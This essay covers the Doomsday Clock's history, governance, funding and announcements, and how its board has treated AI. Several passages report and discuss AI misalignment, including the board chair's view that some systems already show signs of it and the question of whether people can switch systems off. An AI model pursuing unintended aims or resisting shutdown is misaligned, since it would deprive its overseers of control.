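# The Doomsday Clock as an expert alarm without formal authority

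## What is the Doomsday Clock, and what does it mean to lack formal authority?

The Doomsday Clock is a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying its civilisation with technologies of its own making. It belongs to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (the Bulletin), a US nonprofit that publishes a magazine and a website on nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies. Each January the Bulletin announces the Clock's setting, given as the time left until midnight, which stands for the catastrophe. A shorter time means that the people who set the Clock think the catastrophe is nearer. The Science and Security Board, a panel of experts, decides the setting after consulting the Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), dated 27 January, reports that the Science and Security Board set the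 Clock closer to midnight than ever before.

When the Clock's hand moves, no government is legally required to disarm, negotiate or even reply. The Clock is therefore a symbolic alarm, a public warning that changes nobody's legal duties or powers.

### From a petition to a magazine cover

The scientists who started the Bulletin had already given the US government advice it was not obliged to take. They had worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs. In June 1945, according to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, the physicists Leo Szilard and James Franck and several colleagues sent the US secretary of war what is now known as the Franck Report. It proposed that the United States demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area and then use the threat of it to press Japan to surrender. When the proposal failed, they circulated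 a petition against using the weapon, which nearly 70 project employees signed. The United States still bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

By September, Szilard and other scientists in Chicago had formed the Bulletin, which also names Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer among its founders. The scientists now addressed the public as well as officials, but they had no more say than before over what governments did with the bomb.

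The newsletter's first issues were mimeographed collections of articles. In 1947 it became a magazine and needed a cover, so co-founder Hyman Goldsmith asked Martyl Langsdorf, a landscape painter married to a Manhattan Project physicist, to design one. The cover was a cheap job with two colours, a lot of type and little room for a picture, according to the Design Observer's *Designing the Unthinkable* (2010). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Martyl Langsdorf, designer of the Doomsday Clock* quotes her recollection of "a panicky time" when the scientists wanted to inform a public to whom even the word "atom" was alien. She tried several sketches and chose a clock because it conveyed their urgency. The Japan Times' *Doomsday Clock designer Langsdorf dies at 96* (2013) describes the June 1947 cover as a quarter of a clock face on an orange background, with a black hour hand on the twelve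 and a white minute hand approaching 11:53.

Why seven minutes? "It seemed the right time on the page," Langsdorf said; "it suited my eye." So the first setting measured nothing. It became a starting point only in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, when the Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hand from seven minutes to three. From then on a reader could compare each setting with the one before, even though the original seven minutes had come from the layout of a page. (Critics have made a good deal of this when they ask whether a setting can be right or wrong.)

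### The settings since 1947

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* lists every setting up to 2023 and the reasons for each. The Bulletin's *Closer than ever* (2025) and its 2026 statement cover the two moves since then.

| Year | Distance from midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First setting, chosen for its look on the cover |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | The United States and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs |
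| 1963 | 12 minutes | The two countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their tests in the atmosphere |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | The Cold War ended and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty cut nuclear arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korea tested a nuclear weapon; the Bulletin began to count climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear and climate dangers, with online disinformation making both harder to handle |
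| 2023 | 90 seconds | Largely the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | The same dangers continued, and armies made more use of AI |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Major powers grew more aggressive and nationalistic, and cooperation between them decayed |

English (2024), in *A history of the Doomsday Clock in 4 minutes*, counted 25 moves up to January 2024. Two more since then bring the total to 27, with 19 towards midnight and eight away from it. The Bulletin last moved the hand back in January 2010, from five minutes before midnight to six. It cited talks between Washington and Moscow on cutting their arsenals and pledges on carbon emissions made at the Copenhagen climate conference. It has since moved the hand forward eight times.

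The steps have become much smaller too. In 1991 the Bulletin moved the hand back seven minutes, beyond the quarter of a dial that Langsdorf had drawn. In 2025 the board moved it forward one second. The University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reported a further move of four seconds that year.

The Clock's settings express a group's judgement of danger, not a length of time or a probability. A setting of 85 seconds means that the group considers the danger very great and greater than last year, but it does not predict a date for the catastrophe. The hand stood at two minutes to midnight from 1953 until 1960, and the catastrophe did not happen in those seven years. In answers to common questions that Transcend reposted in 2015, the Bulletin calls the Clock a metaphor and a reminder of perils.

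### What midnight stands for

Midnight originally meant nuclear war, so it would be clear when it had arrived. In 1953, after the hydrogen bomb tests, the Bulletin wrote that a few more swings of the pendulum would bring atomic explosions "from Moscow to Chicago" and midnight "for Western civilization".

Midnight took on a wider meaning in 2007, when the Bulletin's board decided to include climate change and new developments in the life sciences and other technologies, and it became harder to picture. The University of Chicago reports that Rachel Bronson, a former director of the Bulletin, has conceded that a clear before and after is much harder to define for the climate. But she said the climate has tipping points beyond which recovery would be very difficult or impossible, although people might not feel the effects until years later. On that reading, humanity could pass midnight without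 noticing. This fits how the Bulletin thinks about slow disasters, but it is awkward for the metaphor, because a clock is meant to be easy for anyone to read.

The Bulletin is concerned with threats that people have made, so an asteroid strike would fall outside the Clock's subject. The threats must also be large enough to end civilisation. In 2021 the Bulletin judged that COVID-19, though lethal on a massive scale, would not obliterate civilisation and was not an existential threat. Midnight therefore means a man-made catastrophe that ends civilisation as we know it, whether or not any people survive.

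The dangers the board discusses now include artificial intelligence. One risk researchers associate with it is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend.

### Authority, influence and legal effect

Formal authority is a recognised right to make decisions that others must follow, or that change their duties or powers. The right belongs to an office or a body, and it comes from an outside source such as a constitution, statute, treaty or contract. It is also limited. A judge's authority to send a defendant to prison, for example, does not extend to giving the neighbours orders about their private lives.

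Influence is the ability to change what people think or do, and it needs no legal right. Robert Rosner, a former chair of the Science and Security Board, calls the Clock "the canary in the coal mine". Miners needed no order to leave when a canary collapsed, because they knew it meant the air was poisonous.

The Bulletin has reached the public through the Clock. Iron Maiden and The Who have mentioned minutes to midnight in songs, and the Clock recurs throughout Alan Moore's graphic novel *Watchmen*. In the second season of the CBS drama *Madam Secretary*, the US secretary of state has to persuade the Bulletin not to move the hand forward, to protect the president's chances of re-election. The plot makes sense only if viewers accept that an announcement with no legal force could lose a president votes. This fame is weak evidence that the Clock influences real governments, but it shows that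 a symbol can become very widely known even when nobody is obliged to pay attention to it.

An everyday case makes the difference plainer. A doctor tells a patient with a suspected infectious disease to stay at home for ten days. This is advice. The patient may have excellent reasons to follow it, and may endanger other people by ignoring it, but ordinarily breaks no law by going to work. Now suppose that the doctor is also a public health officer with a statutory power to quarantine people, and signs an order for the same patient. Going to work is now an offence. The disease is the same in both cases and so is the medical judgement. (The Bulletin has itself likened its work to a doctor's diagnosis, in the answers that Transcend reposted, and the comparison is apt here too, because a diagnosis by itself commands nobody.)

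The example also shows that authority and accuracy are separate. The officer's order binds the patient even if the laboratory mixed up the samples, at least until someone overturns it, while the doctor's advice may be correct and still bind no one. Saying that the Clock lacks formal authority therefore does not criticise the board's judgement, and the distinction of the board's members does not give the Clock that authority.

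The quarantine order is a declaration with legal effect, which is a formal statement that, once made, changes what someone must or may do. It can create a duty, grant a power, or, as many declarations do, both. When an American city declares a snow emergency, car owners typically have a duty to clear their vehicles from the main routes, and the city gains the power to tow any that remain.

Duties and powers differ, though both can be described as a declaration triggering a response. A duty leaves the person under it no lawful choice, even if enforcement is sometimes weak, whereas the holder of a power can choose whether to use it. A city with the right to tow cars, for example, may leave them in place because it has too few trucks. A declaration that grants powers but creates no duties can therefore have legal effect without leading to any action. Anyone who wants a warning to guarantee a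 response has to ask for a duty and specify who would have it.

### Who is speaking, and what must follow

People often misjudge the legal weight of a warning because they tend to infer it from the standing of whoever issues it. They may assume that a warning from an official body is binding when it is only advisory, or that one from a panel of professors is only advisory when it is binding.

On 1 May 2019 the British House of Commons approved a motion declaring an environment and climate emergency. As one house of Parliament, the Commons helps make binding law, but this motion was not a law and gave no company or ministry a new duty. It was a symbolic alarm from a body that has a great deal of formal authority but did not use it in this case.

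The US Preventive Services Task Force is nearly the opposite. It is a panel of volunteer medical experts that grades preventive services such as screening tests. The panel cannot pass laws, but the Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires most private health insurers to cover the services it grades A or B, at no charge to the patient. Its grades can therefore create legal duties for insurers.

The Doomsday Clock is set by a board of experts that a private nonprofit has assembled, and their expertise does not oblige anyone to act on their warnings. The wording of the announcements can obscure this. In its 2026 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that the leaders of the United States, Russia and China "must take the lead" and that citizens "must insist" that they do, but this was a moral appeal. In the same statement, the Bulletin complained that the major powers had not heeded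 the previous year's warning, though they had broken no rule by ignoring it.

The statement also mentions New START, which had the formal authority that the Clock lacks. The treaty, then about to expire, was the last major agreement limiting the strategic nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia deploy. Both governments have a legal duty to respect the ceilings in such a treaty, so its expiry changes what they may lawfully build and deploy, whereas moving the Clock's hand from 89 seconds to 85 had no legal effect.

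A legislature could give the Clock formal authority. The US Congress could, in principle, pass a law requiring the president to report to it on nuclear risk within 60 days of any forward move. The same board could then reach the same setting on the same evidence, but its announcement would create a legal duty.

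## Who sets the Clock, and how is it announced?

Eugene Rabinowitch, the magazine's editor, moved the Clock's hand in 1949 and alone decided whether to move it again until he died in 1973. According to the University of Chicago, he talked with scientists and policy experts around the world, made his decision and explained it in the magazine. His rule, quoted in Legion Magazine, was that the Clock was "not a gauge to register the ups and downs" of international politics and should reflect only basic changes in the constant danger people live with. In keeping with that rule, the hand did not move in October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, according to Popular Science's *The Doomsday Clock is now closer to midnight than ever before*.

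After 1973 the decision passed to the Bulletin's board of directors, which also had to keep the organisation solvent. In *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, Kennette Benedict, who became executive director in October 2005, told Mecklin (2025) that soon after arriving she did not know how she would meet the next month's payroll. She called ten friends and neighbours, asked them for $3,000 each and raised about $30,000 in a week. In 2008 a vote split the board into a Governing Board, which took charge of money and communications, and a Science and Security Board, which took over editorial advice and the Clock. Benedict says the change helped the finances and deepened the Bulletin's scientific authority.

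### The present members

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published biographies of 17 members of its Science and Security Board with its January 2026 statement. Sixteen of them set the Clock. The other, the management consultant David Kuhlman, does not, and belongs to the board only because he chairs the Governing Board. The Bulletin's *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin’s Science and Security Board* (2026) announced that two more members joined in June, so 18 people will decide the next setting if nobody has left since.

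Judging by their biographies, eight of the board's 18 members have spent their careers mainly on nuclear weapons. Jill Hruby, for example, ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for the US warhead stockpile, until January 2025. She joined the board that summer, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Jill Hruby joins the Science and Security Board* (2025). Three members work on climate and energy and two on biological threats. The board also includes a retired air force general and Jerry Brown, a former governor of California. The chair, Daniel Holz, is an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago who belonged to the team that first detected gravitational waves. He also founded the university's Existential Risk Laboratory.

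Two of the board's members work in India and the rest in the United States. None works in Russia or China, although the 2026 statement criticises both countries' leaders at length.

The remaining two of the 18 members have most of the board's expertise in AI. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, is the only member whose main field is AI research. She studies how people and machines form concepts and draw analogies. Herbert Lin of Stanford University works on cyber war, information operations and AI. He sat on the board from 2016 to 2025 and returned in June. Jeffrey Lewis, who joined when Lin returned, is a nuclear specialist who also serves on the Frontier Red Team at the AI company Anthropic. His Stanford profile, CISAC's *Jeffrey Lewis*, also lists this role. It gives the board a view from inside a leading AI developer, but it also means that one of the people judging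 the danger from AI has a role at a company that builds it. None of the biographies mentions research on misalignment.

The board largely chooses its own members. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* lists six duties for the board: identifying new experts for membership, setting the Clock, speaking to the media, serving as the magazine's editorial advisory board, advising the staff on programmes, and keeping the Governing Board and the president informed about man-made threats. No government or scientific academy appoints members, so they are accountable for their judgement mainly to one another and through their professional reputations.

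The Board of Sponsors has a smaller role. Albert Einstein founded it, according to *Panic Time* (Kim, 2020), a profile of the Bulletin in the Columbia Journalism Review. Its members recruit their own successors from among leading figures in science and security, and Starkey (2024) says the purpose is "to reinforce the importance" of the Bulletin's work. Recent sponsors include Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Besides giving their views on the setting, the sponsors mostly lend prestige. The number of Nobel laureates among them has fallen from 13 in Kim's count to nine in the 2025 statement and eight in the 2026 statement.

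### How the board arrives at a number

The board meets twice a year. Between meetings, its members follow their own fields, consult colleagues outside the board and study some subjects in much more detail. Holz called these detailed studies "deep dives" in a February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*. The results appear in the papers attached to each January statement. In 2026 there were four, on nuclear risk, climate change, biosecurity and disruptive technologies.

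The meeting that decides the Clock's setting takes place in Chicago in November. Khalid attended the 2022 meeting, which led to the setting of 90 seconds, as a doctoral student and board fellow. In *Claiming the Doomsday Clock as a Universal Tool*, she recalls being "ready to discuss Doomsday" in a room full of her mentors. The Bulletin also holds its annual gathering in Chicago that month. Kim, who went in 2019, found a few hundred funders and supporters there for workshops and a banquet.

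Holz told Shapira that at the meeting the members look back over the past year and ask whether things are getting better or worse, across all the ways in which civilisation could end. Then they "distill that all into a number". Rachel Bronson, Benedict's successor, gave much the same account in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* and added that nobody feeds data into a computer to get the number. Because the question is about change, each new setting depends heavily on the one before, and a board setting the Clock from scratch might well choose a different time.

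Once the members agree, the editor-in-chief writes up their reasons. John Mecklin did this for more than a decade, and the Bulletin's president thanked him as the writer in a letter printed with his *2020 Doomsday Clock statement*. In the 2018 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists praised his writing for letting a large group of experts "speak with one voice". This makes the statement readable but hides any disagreement. Unlike a court ruling published with its dissents, the statement doesn't show whether everyone wanted 85 seconds or whether half the board wanted 80 and the other half 90. The next statement will probably have a different writer, since Sharon Weinberger has become editor-in-chief, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What’s new at the Bulletin*.

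Bronson told The Walrus that the board also reserved the right to move the hand between its January announcements, but that it chose not to when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 because it had already taken the rising tension into account in 2021. Eleven months later it moved the hand forward ten seconds, largely because of that war. The two decisions are compatible if the war turned out more dangerous than the board had expected, and the board did refer to the war's "mounting dangers" in its 2023 statement. Still, the episode suggests that the board keeps to its annual schedule even when major events happen between announcements.

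How do four fields become one number? Holz was frank about it: "it's informed discussion and consensus, but there's no math involved." He would like to change that. He told Shapira that he was working on a "doomsday equation", which would require the board to write down each danger, give it a starting probability, state how it affects the others and defend every choice. He hopes that it will one day inform the setting, though he finds the exercise worthwhile even if it never does. (He also has a probability of his own for catastrophe, which he keeps apart from the board's decision.)

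His early finding is that the links between dangers matter more than the individual dangers. He said the figure for each risk sounds reasonable on its own, but even mild connections between risks change the total radically. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent in a calm year and 5 per cent in a year with a severe refugee crisis. If one year in ten brings such a crisis, the average chance is 1.4 per cent a year. If climate change then brings a crisis every second year, the average rises to 3 per cent, even though no country has built new warheads. The board already reasons this way when it calls one danger a "threat multiplier" for another. An equation would require it to state the size of that multiplier, which outsiders could then dispute.

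The Doomsday Dashboard of 2015, a display for tracking the threats, was a more modest attempt to show the public what lies behind the Clock. It seems to have fallen out of use. The University of Chicago still says that a public dashboard tracks the threats "constantly", but the Clock menu on the Bulletin's website in 2026 does not list one, and Holz did not mention one when he described how the board decides.

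### Who pays for it

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists took in $3.5 million in the financial year that ended in June 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Individual donors gave 34 per cent, foundations gave 19 per cent, and donated goods and services made up 23 per cent. The magazine earned only 8 per cent, or about $280,000. The University of Chicago has long been a benefactor, and Benedict told Mecklin that it gives the Bulletin free office space in perpetuity. The university's news pages may therefore not be a disinterested source on the Clock.

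The Bulletin depends on donations, so it needs public attention, and the Clock attracts it. According to its annual report, the announcement reliably brings in newsletter subscribers and social media followers. The record gives limited support to the sceptical view that the Bulletin has a motive to keep moving the hand forward because "closest ever" makes a better headline than "no change". In the eleven announcements from 2016 to 2026, the board moved the hand forward six times, never moved it back, and left it unchanged five times.

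The 2008 split was meant to separate fundraising from the Clock, but it does so only partly. According to his biography, Kuhlman does not set the Clock. The biography of Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president and chief executive, who is also on the board, contains no such exclusion. Brown and his wife were among the top sponsors of the Bulletin's 2025 fundraising evening. Some institutional donors also have an interest in the subject. Benedict remembered an early grant from NATO, a nuclear alliance, and Mecklin said that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, has given significant funding for a year of reporting on AI. There is no sign that any donor has influenced a setting, but the Bulletin would have trouble proving that none has, because the board publishes neither votes nor calculations.

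### The announcement

The Bulletin held its first press conference about the Clock in 1998, when it moved the hand after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. The MacArthur Foundation, where Benedict then worked, paid for the event. When the Bulletin later tried to recruit her, she hesitated until the foundation's communications staff "drooled over the Doomsday Clock" and she saw its potential. Her first big announcement came on 17 January 2007. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees, both members of the Board of Sponsors, took part in an event that linked the Royal Society in London with an audience across the Atlantic, and CNN broadcast it live. The same day, the Bulletin unveiled a redesigned Clock, which the design firm Pentagram had drawn for free. The Chicago Tribune and some of the Bulletin's own board thought that adding climate change that year diluted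 the message.

The Bulletin now announces the setting in Washington each January and livestreams the event. Well-known guests join the board members, including Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, in 2020, and the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, in 2026. The Bulletin also announced the 2023 setting in a less solemn format, a 30-second TikTok video. According to Common Dreams, the video shows five Bulletin representatives standing frozen while a voice says that the hand has moved.

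Much of the work of announcing the Clock happens in advance. The 2026 announcement fell on Tuesday 27 January, but the photograph in WRTV's *Doomsday clock now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) shows the Clock already at 85 seconds at a news conference the previous Friday. This suggests an embargo, under which journalists receive news early and agree to hold it until a fixed hour. An embargo allows hundreds of outlets to publish finished stories with pictures at the same moment. The Bulletin also gives campaign groups material in advance, and its annual report names ten groups, including the Arms Control Association and the Future of Life Institute, that used the 2026 setting in emails, articles or posts. Magazines can also build interest before the announcement. Strasser wrote *Who Sets the Doomsday Clock?* (2026) for the January/February issue of Popular Mechanics, before anyone outside the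 Bulletin knew the new time.

Smaller units have helped the board to keep announcing changes. In 2017 it moved the hand by half a minute for the first time, as the World Economic Forum (2017) reported. Another half-minute in 2018 brought the hand to two minutes to midnight, leaving room for only one more whole-minute move before midnight itself. In 2020 the board moved the hand 20 seconds and began to give the time in seconds, at 100. Seconds let it register a worse year, every year if necessary, without declaring the end of civilisation, but they also make the moves harder to interpret. A move from 89 seconds to 85 removes less than a twentieth of the remaining time, and few people could say what that amounts to. The board seems to have recognised this difficulty in 2025, when it moved the hand one second and explained that even so small a move should count as a sign of extreme danger.

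In the notice of his return to the board, Lin referred to "the millions reached by the Doomsday Clock announcement each year", though this is a member's round figure, not a measurement. The announcement is reported abroad. The Philippine news site Interaksyon, for example, carried a Reuters report the next day, *Atomic scientists set ‘Doomsday Clock’ closer to midnight than ever* (2026). According to Kim, the Bulletin's website had about 42,000 visits a month in 2013 and 236,000 by early 2020, and the annual report for 2025 gives a figure of more than 500,000 readers a month. The Clock does not account for all of this growth. The most-read article of 2025, with some 431,000 page views, was about an Iranian enrichment plant that the United States bombed soon afterward. But Mecklin says that when he tells people at parties where he works, they look blank until he mentions the Clock.

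According to an interview in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, some people write to the Bulletin to complain, starting with "You're scaring my kids!", while others thank it for admitting that things are going badly.

### January 2026: from 89 seconds to 85

*Failure of Leadership* (Starkey, 2026), the press release for the 2026 setting, took its headline from the board's main complaint. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blamed leaders who had become complacent or whose policies made the dangers worse, as well as the growing hostility between the major powers.

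The nuclear case came first and was the most detailed. Three conflicts involving nuclear powers had threatened to escalate in 2025: the war in Ukraine, 88 hours of fighting between India and Pakistan in May, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June. After the strikes, nobody could say what had become of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs. China was adding warheads, the United States was planning a missile defence system with interceptors in space, and New START was about to expire. Holz said that for the first time in over half a century there would be "nothing preventing a runaway nuclear arms race".

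On climate, the board cited record levels of carbon dioxide, about 150 per cent of the pre-industrial level, and the Trump administration's campaign against renewable energy. In biology, it emphasised a newer fear, "mirror life", meaning laboratory-made cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Immune systems and predators might fail to stop such cells, which could then spread through most ecosystems. The board also cited the weakening of American public health agencies, the military use of AI and AI-generated disinformation. It said the rise of nationalistic autocracy makes all these threats harder to reverse, but did not treat it as an existential threat in itself.

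The statement then turned to remedies, and most of them have a named addressee.

| Who | What the board asked for |
|---|---|
| The United States and Russia | Resume talks on limiting their nuclear arsenals |
| All nuclear-armed states | Avoid destabilising missile defences and keep to the moratorium on explosive tests |
| The international community | Prevent the creation of mirror life and make it less likely that anyone uses AI to create biological threats |
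| The US Congress | Reject the president's policy on renewable energy and pay for a rapid cut in fossil fuel use |
| The United States, Russia and China | Discuss guidelines for AI in their armed forces, above all in nuclear command and control |
| Citizens | Insist that their leaders act |

These are mostly requests to talk, and none has a deadline. The attached papers contain more specific requests, and an outsider could check a year later whether anyone had met them. In the paper on nuclear risk, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked Washington and Moscow to keep to New START's central limits after the treaty lapsed, exchange data as a sign of good faith, and start negotiating immediately. In the biosecurity paper, it asked for public health research and surveillance to return to their 2024 levels.

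The statement gives many reasons for moving the hand forward but doesn't explain why it moved four seconds, four times as far as the year before. Nor does it explain how much of the move was due to New START and how much to the climate. The papers also report some good news. Renewable sources overtook coal in the world's electricity supply in the first half of 2025, and China's fossil fuel emissions had levelled off. This may have reduced the move by a second or two or had no effect.

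Holz's account of the process suggests that the board has published no calculation because it never made one. Eighty-five seconds was the number that the people in the room could agree on. The nuclear paper doesn't give governments a calculation either. According to the paper, its proposals would "help push the Doomsday Clock away from midnight", but a president could not learn from it whether a successor to New START would move the Clock back one second or sixty.

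## How has the Clock treated AI?

None of the four papers that the board published with the January 2026 setting is about AI alone. The board discusses AI mainly in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), alongside satellites, missile defence and cuts to American research budgets. The board has long grouped AI with other new technologies. It named AI almost eight years before ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a household subject, appeared in November 2022.

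### Before ChatGPT

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Five Minutes Is Too Close* (January 2014), an open letter to the UN secretary-general and the Security Council, lists "killer robots" among emerging dangers but does not mention AI by name. The board wrote that sophisticated robots might help governments respond to disasters, or that someone might program them to hunt and kill people. It expected military robotics to strain the laws of war much as nuclear weapons do.

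A year later the board mentioned AI by name. SYNENERGENE, a European project on synthetic biology, reported that the board had cited AI among its reasons for moving the hand from five minutes to three in January 2015. This probably overstates AI's part. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' own summary of the move, reprinted in its 2017 publication *It is two and a half minutes to midnight*, attributes it to unchecked climate change, the modernisation of nuclear weapons and the size of the arsenals.

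In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016), under the heading "More attention to emerging technological threats", the board named AI, "particularly for use in robotic weapons", alongside biotechnology and cyber as fields that could create risks on a global scale. It said nothing else about AI and used the word "existential" only for nuclear weapons and climate change. TechRadar made the warning more dramatic with the headline *Scientists behind Doomsday Clock warn of impending Skynet future*, a reference to the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer turns on humanity. The board had written about weapons that people would build and use, and had asked governments to create institutions to study the misuse of new technologies.

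Mecklin (2018) used the Bulletin's early years to explain why an organisation of nuclear scientists concerns itself with AI. Rabinowitch had expected the atom bomb to be only "the first of many dangerous presents from Pandora's box of modern science". Mecklin counted AI among the newer dangers, along with cyberweapons, synthetic biology and advanced robotics.

The main text of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' January 2017 Clock statement discussed "autonomous machine systems", which included self-driving cars as well as weapons. Only Bronson's foreword used the term AI. The Bulletin's board wrote that, without good governance, the threats from such machines could become existential "in coming decades". It considered the threats limited for the time being and proposed to monitor them. It worried most about a weapon that decides to kill without human input.

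Autonomous weapons appear again in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018), though its section on emerging technologies doesn't contain the words "artificial intelligence". The board now said that these weapons, the hacking of connected devices and the misuse of gene editing "already pose potential global security risks", and that monitoring them was no longer enough.

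*A new abnormal*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2019 statement, devotes a paragraph to AI. The board wrote that machine intelligence was advancing at "a rapid and largely unmanaged pace" and would have growing military, economic and social effects. It was again most concerned about weapons that kill without supervision. It also wanted countries to develop a cooperative system for managing AI, but none of the statement's six closing recommendations mentions AI.

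In these years the board did not yet connect disinformation with AI. In 2017 Bronson described a Pakistani minister who had threatened Israel with nuclear weapons on Twitter after reading a fabricated news story. In 2019 the board devoted several paragraphs to "cyber-enabled information warfare", meaning the use of social media to spread lies cheaply and aim them at chosen groups.

### From ChatGPT to the 2026 statement

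By January 2024, AI appeared in a heading, "AI and other disruptive technologies to watch", in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024). Under it, the board called the advance of generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request, the previous year's most significant development in disruptive technology. It reported that models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, had led "some respected experts" to worry about existential risks. The board called the point "highly contested" and did not side with these experts. It said that others find such risks speculative and a distraction from the harm AI already does.

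It then argued that AI can do physical harm only through a link to devices that act on the physical world. If someone connected a nuclear launch button to ChatGPT, humanity would face an existential threat, but that threat "would be from nuclear weapons, not AI". The board feared "bad human decisions" to put AI in control of important systems. On this view, people can avoid the danger by not giving AI that control.

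Software needs a route into the physical world, and many exist. In its 2019 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned that hackers could sabotage the networks that control finance and power, which reach more than 20 billion personal devices. A sufficiently capable AI system could presumably use whatever a hacker can use, even if nobody had decided to put it in control. In 2024, the Bulletin's board described one existing link between software and the physical world, a laboratory run by robots that made new materials using the output of language models.

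Most of the other AI dangers in the 2024 statement come from people using AI for bad ends. The board mentioned authoritarian governments that monitor and censor their citizens, and American plans to deploy thousands of autonomous, non-nuclear weapons within two years. It now also linked AI to disinformation, writing that AI could "vastly accelerate" the corruption of public information. In the section on biology, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned that AI tools might "radically empower individuals to misuse biology". The board was fairly hopeful about regulation, and welcomed the European Union's proposed rules, President Biden's executive order on AI and two international declarations, one backed by 28 countries and the other by 51.

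In February 2024 Bronson, then still chief executive, put the board's view more bluntly in a recording that Shapira later played to Holz. She said that many of the people developing AI were calling it existential, and that the Bulletin felt it should listen because this sounded so familiar. But the board was "not yet convinced that it's existential", or that AI had become more than "a tool that individuals still have control over". So her test was whether people could lose control of AI, which is what misalignment researchers worry about, though she didn't use the word "misalignment".

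By January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists included AI in the opening paragraph of its Clock statement, listing "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" with nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology and "other apocalyptic dangers". AI was the only one of the four named threats that the board described as potential.

The attached paper from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists first discusses accuracy. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, still "hallucinate", or present falsehoods as facts, and people increasingly rely on them in critical processes. The board also mentioned researchers' concern that someone will use AI to design new pathogens. It regarded military planning and logistics as fairly harmless uses of AI but worried about command and control, above all of nuclear weapons. The head of US Strategic Command, which would carry out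 a nuclear strike, had said that a human would always make the final decision but that AI might become part of the systems that advise that human. The board replied that people could come to depend too heavily on systems whose reasoning they cannot inspect. An officer who has only a few minutes to judge a warning may have little choice but to trust the system.

Support for regulating AI had weakened. The Trump administration had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and American officials and industry lobbyists were pressing the European Union to delay or weaken its AI law.

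The 2026 texts no longer report that some experts think AI itself might end civilisation. They refer instead to "significant public debate" about AI's potential risks, which the board attributed to the models' growing sophistication and doubts about their accuracy. But inaccuracy, or hallucination, is a different problem from misalignment. A misaligned model may get every fact right and use the facts for a purpose nobody gave it, so greater accuracy could make it more dangerous.

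| Danger | 2016 to 2019 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The board's main worry about AI | "Of particular concern" | One military use among several |
| AI in nuclear command | Not mentioned | A thought experiment about ChatGPT | The main military worry |
| AI-made disinformation | Disinformation discussed without AI | AI could speed it up greatly | AI could "supercharge" it |
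| AI and biological weapons | Biological threats discussed without AI | AI could help individuals misuse biology | AI could help design new pathogens |
| Loss of control over AI | In 2017, autonomous machines might become an existential threat in later decades | A contested view among experts | Not mentioned |

### Has AI ever moved the hand?

The board moved the Clock's hand forward seven times from 2015 to 2026, and AI contributed to at most two of those moves. For the half-minute move in 2017, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited nuclear and climate dangers, Donald Trump's statements as a candidate and president-elect, and Russian interference in the American election. In 2018, the Bulletin added that the United States had retreated from its leading role in the world. AI was not among the main reasons for the 2020 and 2023 moves either.

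The Clock's board included AI among the threats it cited in 2025 because armies were using it more, but moved the hand only one second that year. In 2026 AI was one of many threats listed, and the board attributed the four-second move to a "failure of leadership" that made all of them worse. Since the board doesn't publish how it weights each threat, outsiders can't tell how much AI contributed to the move, if at all.

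The hand also stayed where it was in 2016, 2019 and 2024. The 2024 decision is the most striking because, the year after GPT-4 came out, the board gave AI more prominence than any other new technology but still left the Clock at 90 seconds. Good news elsewhere may have offset the bad news about AI, or the board may have thought that a contested danger shouldn't move the hand.

### What Holz thinks about misalignment

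In February 2026, Shapira told Holz that the Bulletin had never explicitly acknowledged the risk of misalignment. "We may not explicitly list it," Holz replied, but he said that the board certainly discussed it and that it was one of the reasons the board called AI a growing concern. He thought some AI systems already showed signs of misalignment. He also thought that what the board had written about regulation and guardrails reflected the alignment problem, including the question of whether people could switch a system off. "At least that's what I have in mind when I read this document," he added, and he promised to read it again. He expected later statements to be more specific.

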